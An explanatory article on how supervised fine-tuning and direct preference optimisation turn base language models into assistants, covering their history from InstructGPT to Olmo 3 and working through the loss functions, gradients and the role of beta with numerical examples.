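# Supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation: how the two phases of post-training fit together

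## From a text predictor to an assistant in two phases

Developers can turn a language model that predicts text into an assistant that answers requests by using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). In SFT, they train the model to reproduce example answers to prompts. In DPO, they train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, so that it favours the better one more than it did before. Both phases come after pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text that gives the model most of its abilities. They are part of post-training, which covers all later training that shapes how the model answers.

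### What a base model does with a question

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns high probability to the token that came next in a very large collection of documents, many of them web pages. The resulting model, before any post-training, is called a base model.

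That objective doesn't specifically reward answering questions. On the web, a question may well be followed by more questions or by multiple-choice options, and a base model may continue a prompt in the same way. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes the poor behaviour of GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, partly to the gap between predicting the next word and doing what a user wants. When OpenAI prompted GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.

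The full research paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), gives similar examples. When GPT-3 was given a request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it returned three more story requests. When asked a question about a few lines of Python code, it produced four multiple-choice options. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the problem but did not select among the outputs, and they note that GPT-3 answers the Python question about half the time.

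The base model can often do a task, but not reliably on request. OpenAI described its post-training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, citing as evidence that the process used less than 2% of the computing and data used in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues put the SFT of their largest model at 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one such unit is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second), about 0.13% of the 3,640 used for pretraining.

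### The training data of each phase

SFT and DPO need different training records, and an arithmetic problem from a chat benchmark shows the difference. A startup invests $8,000 in software development in its first year and half as much in its second. How much does it invest in total?

| Part of the record | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The startup question | The startup question |
| Better answer | $8,000, then half of that, $4,000, so $12,000 (the demonstration) | The same answer (chosen) |
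| Worse answer | None | The total is $16,000 (rejected) |

Both totals are real model outputs. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) published them in *Zephyr* to compare their model after SFT alone, which gave $16,000, with the model after DPO, which gave $12,000. They chose the prompt because it showed the contrast well. The two answers were not training data, but with the prompt they have the same format as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one.

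From the demonstration, the model learns to put more probability on each token of the good answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The demonstration holds no information about $16,000, the answer that is fluent, confident and wrong. The preference pair includes that answer and marks it as the worse of two, but doesn't record why it is worse or by how much. The chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, not excellent, which makes pairs attractive to collect. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one.

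### Policy, checkpoint, log-probability and KL divergence

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It refers to the model as a probability distribution π(y | x) over whole answers y to a prompt x. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training. DPO usually starts with two copies of the checkpoint that SFT produced. Training changes one copy, the policy, while the other stays frozen as the reference model against which DPO measures every change in the policy.

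The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens so far. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the answer has a probability of 0.09. Such products shrink very fast. An answer of 200 tokens at 0.5 each has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which is awkward to compute with, so researchers take logarithms and add instead of multiplying:

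log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This sum is the answer's log-probability, which is about −139 for the 200-token answer. Log-probabilities are zero or negative, and a value nearer zero means a more probable answer. Longer answers tend to have lower log-probabilities just because the sum has more terms.

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. To find the divergence of the policy from the reference model, one draws answers from the policy, computes the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's for each answer, and averages the results. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 using natural logarithms. KL divergence is never negative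 and is zero only when the two distributions match. Lambert uses this property to derive DPO in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training.

### From InstructGPT to Tülu 3

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT from GPT-3 and set the pattern for what followed. In the first of three steps, about 40 contractors supplied demonstration answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with these answers. In the second, contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, and the team used such pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that the contractors would probably prefer.

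The last step was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and the update made high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the SFT checkpoint, because a policy that drifts too far can produce answers that score well with the reward model but are poor.

The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The SFT model did better than GPT-3 given a carefully written prompt, and reinforcement learning improved on SFT. "Better" here means preferred by a small hired group who followed OpenAI's written instructions and agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

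The second and third steps were hard to reproduce because they require several models at once and constant sampling from the policy while it trains. In May 2023 Rafailov and colleagues kept SFT as the first step but replaced the other two with DPO, a single loss on a fixed set of preference pairs that needs only the policy and the reference model. Their experiments covered sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, so they did not show whether the method would produce a good general assistant or still work on models ten times larger.

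By Lambert's account, most of the open models that were considered aligned in the spring of 2023 had been through only SFT, and researchers did not find data and settings that made DPO work until about the autumn. He credits Zephyr and Tülu 2 with the breakthrough. He co-authored both, but the published results support his claim reasonably well.

Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face built Zephyr from Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, without using any human labels. For SFT, they used dialogues generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. An early version of the model prefaced its answers with remarks about having no personal experiences, even when asked how to clean a car, so the team filtered 1.47 million dialogues down to about 200,000. For DPO, they used 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various models and a GPT-4 score for every answer. They used the highest-scoring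 answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors.

Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, while Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, scored 6.86. However, GPT-4 is the LLM judge on MT-Bench, meaning the language model that scores the answers, and it had also picked the chosen answers used to train Zephyr. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is biased towards models trained on its outputs and towards long answers, and they found Zephyr much weaker than the proprietary models at mathematics and coding. Still, the result shows that a small team could run the whole sequence cheaply and get a competitive chat model.

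It was still unclear whether DPO would work on larger models. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) reused Zephyr's DPO settings for Tülu 2, a family of models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and training was stable at every size. At 70 billion, DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, from 86.6% to 95.1%. The average over the team's seven tests fell from 73.8 to 72.1 because the score on one multilingual question-answering test dropped from 53.6 to 35.8. Most of the other scores stayed roughly the same, and the average without the multilingual test rose by about one point.

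For Llama 3, in July 2024, Meta ran the two phases as a loop. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a conversation between Lambert and a former colleague, reports six rounds. In each round, Meta trained a reward model, sampled several answers to every prompt, kept the ones that the reward model scored highest, fine-tuned on those and then applied DPO. The next round started from the best models of the previous one. The recipe thus used a reward model again, but only to filter SFT data, and there was no reinforcement learning on live samples.

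*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that SFT on short texts alone damaged the model's handling of long documents. Meta's researchers fixed this by mixing in long synthetic examples, which made up 0.1% of the SFT data. The DPO data needed no such examples as long as the SFT checkpoint already handled long texts well. The researchers suspected that DPO on short texts did no harm because it ran for fewer training steps than SFT.

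*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) returned to a single pass of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model only when an automatic check finds its answer correct. The team, mostly at the Allen Institute, used about 939,000 prompts for SFT and assembled about 354,000 preference pairs, many of which compared the SFT checkpoint's answers with those of other models. The team chose DPO over PPO for the middle stage because DPO was simpler and took fewer resources to experiment with.

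The model trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion parameters averaged 60.6 over twelve benchmarks after SFT, 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 after RLVR. The 70-billion-parameter version averaged 72.6, 76.2 and 76.2. DPO raised these averages far more than RLVR did, but RLVR targeted only a few skills and did improve them. For example, the smaller model's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 84.3 to 87.6 during RLVR. The smaller model's safety score fell from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR. Lambert and colleagues released the data and the checkpoint from every stage, so outside researchers can study each phase separately.

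In 2026, some open recipes, including the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, still run SFT and then DPO before reinforcement learning. Many of the leading ones have dropped DPO, as Timbers observes in the Interconnects conversation, and instead incorporate preferences through the reward in a much larger reinforcement learning stage.

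## How supervised fine-tuning works

SFT trains the model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but it uses demonstrations written as conversations. Only some of the tokens count towards the loss.

### The chat template and the mask

A model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, so developers use a chat template to mark where each message starts and who wrote it. The template is a short script that puts reserved tokens around every message and labels it with a role. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual roles as system (standing instructions from the developer), user (the person asking) and assistant (the model). When someone uses the finished model, the script adds the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model generates tokens until it produces the marker that closes the turn. DPO and reinforcement learning use the same format.

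A base model is unlikely to produce the closing marker after a short answer, so SFT teaches it when to stop by treating the marker as part of the answer. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), for example, the loss covers the response tokens and the end-of-text marker after them. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) added a new end-of-turn token because the existing end-of-sequence token might already have other meanings for the base model.

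The whole conversation passes through the model during training, but a mask gives the assistant's tokens a weight of 1 in the loss and all other tokens a weight of 0. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), the loss covers everything between an assistant marker and the next user marker, so a conversation with four assistant turns contributes four responses to the loss, each with all the earlier messages as context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the prompt is left out because the model should learn to answer questions rather than predict them, and because training on prompts can lead it to memorise them.

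Tool results should be masked too. If a model calls a weather service, it should use the reported temperature but not learn to make one up. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) masks tool results along with the user's words. Tool results can be hard to mask in practice. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports on Apertus 1.5, an open model family from a group of Swiss universities. Earlier Apertus models had ordinary brackets around tool results, but brackets merge with neighbouring characters into hundreds of different tokens, so a mask couldn't pick them out reliably. The team had to introduce special start and end markers.

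### One training step

With the mask in place, the loss for a conversation is

L = −(1/N) Σₜ mₜ log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the whole conversation, mₜ is the mask, and N is the number of tokens with a mask of 1. This is the cross-entropy loss. For a single answer, it is the negative of the log-probability from the previous section, divided by the answer's length.

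Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the demonstrated answer has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and the end-of-turn marker. Partway through training, the model might give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8.

| Answer token | Probability p | Loss (−log p) | Upward push on its score (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Full stop | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.8 |
| End-of-turn marker | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.2 |

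The three losses add up to 2.53, so their mean is about 0.84. Almost two thirds of the total comes from the full stop, the token to which the model gave the lowest probability.

The last column follows from how a model computes probabilities. The model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, exponentiates the scores, and divides each result by the total. At any one position, the derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is p − 1 for the demonstrated token and p for every other token, where p is that token's probability. Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its derivative, so it raises the demonstrated token's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other token's score in proportion to p.

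Suppose that at the second position the model gives the full stop a probability of 0.2, a comma 0.6, "is" 0.15 and "and" 0.05. After one step of size 1 on the scores, the full stop rises to about 0.47 and the comma falls to about 0.35, while the other two barely change. The scores of all three alternatives fell, but nearly all of the full stop's gain in probability came from the comma because it was the most likely of them.

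Real training changes the scores indirectly, using backpropagation to turn the desired changes into small adjustments to the model's parameters, averaged over a batch of examples. The same parameters produce the scores in every context, so a demonstration about France can also improve the answer to a question about Peru. It can also impair abilities that the demonstrations don't cover.

At every position, the model predicts the next token from the demonstrated tokens before it, even if it would have generated different ones. In the example, it predicts the end-of-turn marker from text ending in "Paris" and a full stop, although it would more often have put a comma after "Paris". This is called teacher forcing, and it lets the program compute the loss at all positions in a single pass.

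### Building the data for Olmo 3 Think and Apertus 1.5

Olmo 3 Think is the version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe an SFT set of about 2.27 million examples for the 7-billion-parameter model. About 42% of the examples are mathematics and science, 30% are code, and 20% are chat and precise instructions. The rest are safety prompts, other languages and a few small sets.

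The team took most prompts from existing open collections and had other models write the answers. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, completed mathematical traces that had been cut short and wrote up to 16 solutions for each coding problem. The team then filtered the code by running it against test cases. For prompts with checkable constraints, such as a required format, a program checked every answer and the team kept only the correct ones. DeepSeek R1 answered the chat and safety prompts.

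Further filters removed examples with unfinished traces, heavy repetition, mentions of other developers' models, or answers in which at least 5% of the characters were Chinese. Most filters removed about 1% of a data set or less, but a few removed much more. A new batch of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, shrank from about 75,000 to 36,000. The team also removed examples that overlapped with its test questions.

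Ettinger and colleagues chose their mix of training data by fine-tuning a model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then repeating the run with up to 100,000 examples added from one other source at a time. Adding instructions built around invented personas raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. Almost every source helped on at least one test, so the final mix contains some of each. These trials used an internal checkpoint of the older OLMo 2, so the team had to assume that the results would carry over to the newer model.

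The team limited the final runs to two passes through the data to avoid overfitting, and these runs covered about 45 billion tokens. The team tried several learning rates, which set the size of each update, and compared the resulting checkpoints on benchmarks and in informal conversations. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it merged two checkpoints trained at different learning rates by taking a weighted average of their parameters.

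Apertus 1.5 has 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions, and a user can switch its reasoning on or off. To fine-tune it, Xu and colleagues assembled about 3.7 million text examples, of which 41% are multilingual or regional, including 46,000 in varieties of Romansh. They also had to decide which examples should include a reasoning trace. In their trials, training on traces raised mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points when the model reasoned before answering, but lowered scores on two instruction-following tests by 12 to 14 points, mostly because about a quarter of the model's traces became repetitive and never finished.

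They kept traces only for prompts the model seemed unable to solve without them. To identify these, they trained an auxiliary 8-billion-parameter model without traces and had it try each prompt eight times. If at least one attempt was correct, they kept the example without a trace. If all eight failed, they included a trace that led to a verified answer. This left 99% of the instruction-following prompts without traces, but only 10 to 40% of the mathematics prompts, depending on the source. The method works only for prompts with checkable answers. It also chooses which examples get traces based on what the smaller model can solve, although the 70-billion-parameter model, which was trained on the same mixture, could probably have solved more of the problems unaided.

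Some of the data teaches the model what not to do. For example, the team added tool descriptions to about 132,000 conversations with no tool calls, because a model that is shown tools only when it should use them doesn't learn to ignore them.

SFT still damaged an ability that the data did not cover. After training on sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, the smaller model's score on finding information in texts of 262,144 tokens fell from 54.8 to 8.3, while its scores on short texts held up. Meta had encountered the same problem with Llama 3 and solved it by adding a few long examples. Xu and colleagues ran a second round of SFT at the full length.

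### A thousand examples or several million

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The team wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from a collection of language tasks. Annotators compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts and judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 machine-generated examples.

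From this, the team proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. The best evidence for it may be a smaller experiment in the same paper. LIMA's original training data contained only single exchanges. When the team added 30 longer conversations, the share of excellent replies in such conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues are very unlikely to have taught the model to converse from nothing, which suggests that it had already learned much of this ability in pretraining.

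In another experiment, increasing the data up to 16-fold brought no improvement. However, the experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model, all the extra examples came from Stack Exchange, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers for helpfulness. The result shows that adding more examples of the same kind soon stops making a model sound more helpful, but other kinds of data might still make it more accurate.

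Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a benchmark of such problems, the LIMA-trained copy answered 14.7% correctly and the mathematics-trained copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained copy 0.24% of the time. LIMA's headline results are preferences of this kind, so they are weak evidence of whether the answers are correct.

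The same researchers sorted the models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full 7,500 problems. The training problems came from the same benchmark as the test, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the benchmark's problems.

Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring the information that it takes to adapt a model. They define the complexity of a task T at performance level δ, given a model with parameters θ, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with the model's help:

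C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or parameter changes it contains. The hypothesis holds if short programs can make a pretrained model good at many tasks that would need very long programs without the model. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers looked for the shortest programs they could find. With the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) reached 72.2% on GSM8K. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

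These figures are compatible with those of Raghavendra and colleagues. A strong base model needs only a small amount of information to reach most of its final performance, but it may need far more to gain the last points. The stronger claim that post-training changes only style does not hold. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that the hypothesis fits how the models it studied represent a text, but that in some of them, including Olmo 3 Think, post-training reduced the information available at the point where the model answers.

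LIMA is therefore evidence that about a thousand careful examples can teach a large base model the manner of an assistant. The millions of examples in the newer sets serve other purposes, such as teaching the model to produce long reasoning traces, write working code, call tools and use less common languages. The Olmo 3 trials show that particular sources improve particular skills, but not that the final set had to be so large. Repetition also inflates the count. The largest mathematics source has 753,000 records, but it includes each problem about 16 times with different solutions, which leaves roughly 50,000 distinct problems.

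### What the loss cannot express

The loss has no term for a worse answer, however large the data set. In the Paris example, the update made the comma less likely because the model had given it a high probability, even though "Paris, on the Seine" would have been a good answer. The update would have been the same if the most likely alternative had begun a false statement.

The loss also gives every answer token the same weight. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and its correctness depends on one of them, the final figure. Raising that token's probability from 0.01 to 0.9 lowers the mean loss by about 0.02. Raising the other 199 from 0.80 to 0.82 lowers it by about the same amount but leaves the answer wrong. The gradient is larger for tokens to which the model gives a low probability, but it is as large for an unusual turn of phrase as for an equally improbable corrected sum.

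The loss can therefore be a poor guide to quality. Zhou and colleagues tracked perplexity, which is e raised to the mean loss, on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples held out of training. Perplexity rose as training went on, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but the model's answers improved. They chose checkpoints by hand instead, using 50 development prompts separate from the 300 test prompts.

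A third limit comes from teacher forcing. During SFT, the model learns to continue text that a person or another model wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes a mistake in the second line of a calculation, it has to continue from an error. Clean demonstrations rarely contain errors, so SFT has given it little training in recovering from them. The endless repetition in the Apertus trials fits this explanation, since the model had learned from finished traces, many of them written by stronger models, but Xu and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

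Developers can reduce the mismatch by fine-tuning on the model's own best answers, as Meta did in each round for Llama 3. The loss still uses only the selected answers, so the model learns nothing from the rejected ones. Developers can also run out of demonstrations good enough to improve the model. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on another model's reasoning traces reduced the performance of Olmo 3 Think.

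## How direct preference optimisation works

Unlike the SFT loss, the DPO loss includes a worse answer for the model to move away from. It takes four lines of code, but its exact form is derived from the reinforcement learning step of InstructGPT. Earlier researchers had found a formula for the optimal policy in that step, given a reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, so that preference pairs could train the policy directly.

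### From preferences to rewards

Suppose that every answer to a prompt has a hidden score for quality, its reward r, and that people who compare two answers usually pick the one with the higher reward, but not always. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns this into a formula. In the notation of *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), each answer has a strength of e^r, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is A's share of the combined strength:

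P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) gives 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a probability. A difference of 0 between r(A) and r(B) gives a probability of 0.5. If r(A) is higher by 1, the probability is 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to both rewards has no effect.

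The model assigns each answer a single reward, which is the derivation's main assumption about people. It therefore cannot represent annotators who value different things. It also rules out ties and cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Real preferences fit the model only roughly, as the disagreements among OpenAI's contractors suggest.

Developers who train a separate reward model minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the preference pairs, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. DPO uses the same loss but computes r from the policy itself.

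### The best policy for a given reward

Suppose for now that the true reward is available. The policy should earn a high reward on average without moving far from the reference model, so the goal is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average covers the prompts x and the answers y that the policy π generates for them. The setting β (beta) controls how strongly the objective penalises distance from the reference model π_ref. As in InstructGPT, this penalty keeps the policy near answers that a learned reward can score accurately. Rafailov and colleagues add that without the penalty, the policy may end up generating only a few high-scoring answers.

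The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, of log(π/π_ref), so both terms fit under one average:

maximise the average of r − β log(π/π_ref)

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, provided that β is greater than zero:

minimise the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β

Because r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), subtracting it is the same as dividing inside the other logarithm:

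minimise the average of log[π / (π_ref × e^(r/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the quantity in the denominator. That quantity is not a probability distribution, however, because its values don't add up to 1 over all the answers. Dividing it by its own total, Z(x), gives a proper distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy has no effect on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled.

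Here is the result for a prompt with only three possible answers.

| Answer | Reward | Reference | Best policy, β = 5 | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With β = 5 the policy barely differs from the reference model, while with β = 0.5 it puts 80% of its probability on the best answer.

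The algebra needs two more assumptions. The first is that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, since multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. A language model formally meets this condition because it exponentiates its scores, though many of the probabilities are tiny. The second is that the policy can assign any probabilities to the answers, while a real model can produce only those that some setting of its parameters allows.

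### Turning the policy into a reward

Nobody can calculate π* directly from the formula, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ answers of 200 tokens alone. But the formula also works in the other direction. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

In the three-answer example with β = 1, the log-ratio term is 0.973 for answer C and −0.027 for answer B. Each term is lower than the answer's true reward (2 for C and 1 for B) by log Z, which is 1.027. The difference between the two terms is still exactly 1, the true difference in reward.

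The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of the two answers in a preference pair. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so they have the same Z(x), which cancels in the subtraction. The probability that people prefer the chosen answer therefore depends only on π* and π_ref.

The last step puts the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π*, and adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair the loss is

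L = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

where every probability is conditional on the prompt. Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. Their difference is the reward margin. The formula has no explicit KL term. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, point out, the constraint enters only through the reference model.

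*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes the substitution of π for π* as an approximation. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) treats DPO as a statistical estimate of the hidden reward, limited to rewards that the policy's parameters can express. Exact equivalence with reinforcement learning therefore assumes an idealised policy and ample data. For a real model, the equivalence explains the form of the loss but does not guarantee the result.

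### One preference pair, worked through

For each pair, the training program needs the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under both the policy and the reference model, four values in all. Each is a sum over the answer's tokens and leaves out the prompt tokens, as in SFT. Because the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its values once and store them. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does this before the first update, so the reference model doesn't have to stay in memory. Lambert estimates that this saves about half of peak memory.

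In this example, β = 0.1, and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −20 and the rejected answer −18. The table shows the starting point and three states the policy might reach.

| Policy: chosen, rejected | Change from reference | Reward margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20, −18 (start) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| −19, −22 | +1, −4 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
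| −22, −15 | −2, +3 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.62 |
| −18, −46 | +2, −28 | 3.0 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

In the second row, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the chosen answer and 0.1 × −4 = −0.4 for the rejected one. The margin is 0.5, σ(0.5) is about 0.62, and the loss, −log σ(0.5), is about 0.474.

The loss starts at 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, regardless of which answer is more probable under the reference model. The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being the better one. In this pair, the reference model gives the rejected answer 7.4 times the probability of the chosen one. By the second row, the chosen answer is 20 times as probable as the rejected one under the policy.

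The loss measures only this shift in the odds, so it can fall while the policy still prefers the rejected answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that when the reference model prefers the rejected answer, training has to overcome those odds. Suppose the reference log-probabilities had been −20 for the better answer and −12 for the rejected one, and the policy had moved to −19 and −16. The changes are again +1 and −4, so the loss is again 0.474, but the policy still gives the rejected answer 20 times the probability of the better one. The loss can also fall while the better answer becomes less probable, because the margin grows when both log-probabilities fall and the rejected one falls faster.

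### The gradient and its weight

The gradient shows how the loss responds to small changes in the parameters:

∇L = −β × w × (∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected))

with w = σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen)

Each training step moves the model's weights against the gradient, so the term for the chosen answer acts as an ordinary SFT update and the term for the rejected answer acts as an SFT update in reverse. Both are multiplied by β × w, which is 0.05 at the start of the worked example.

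The weight w comes from the sigmoid and lies between 0 and 1. It is above a half when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward, as in the third row of the table, and approaches zero once the margin is large and positive. Each update therefore comes mostly from pairs that the model does not yet rank correctly. In the last row, w is 0.05, so that pair hardly affects training any more.

Without this weight, training can keep lowering the rejected answer's probability indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues tested a simpler method, unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one without the weight. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote a word or two and then repeated "when" dozens of times. Their unlikelihood loss also had no reference model, so the failure shows the danger of lowering the rejected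 answer's probability without restraint but doesn't isolate the effect of the weight.

Subtracting the two updates also cancels them exactly for any words that both answers begin with, because the context and next token are the same in each. Training therefore acts only from the point where the answers diverge. For the startup question, if a wrong answer copied the right one up to the final figure, the whole update would fall on the figure and whatever followed it. The SFT loss cannot target the update in this way. However, most real pairs diverge within a few words, and after that DPO, like SFT, cannot identify which tokens made one answer better.

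### What β and the learning rate control

In the derivation, β weights the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose people prefer the chosen answer 80% of the time in a large set of similar comparisons. The loss is lowest when σ(margin) equals 0.8, which requires a margin of 1.39. With β = 0.1, the policy has to change the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities by 13.9. With β = 0.5, a change of 2.8 is enough. A larger β therefore lets the policy match the same preferences while staying closer to the reference model.

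Lambert says that the data and β fix DPO's distance from the reference model in advance, whereas online reinforcement learning can adjust the penalty during training. This is true of the ideal solution, but most preference data sets have only one label for each pair. The recorded preference is then 100%, and no finite margin is large enough to match it. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and the policy stops changing only because the weight shrinks or the run ends. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a similar synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted but an alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), did not. IPO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and sets a finite target of 1/(2β) for the change in the log-probability difference. With β = 0.1 the target is 5, which the pair in the second row of the table would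 have reached exactly.

β also multiplies the gradient, and this complicates the picture. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate and varied only β. If β merely set the price of distance, the smallest value should have let the policy move furthest. Instead, the smallest values left it almost where it began, because the updates were too weak. The KL divergence from the reference model was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01.

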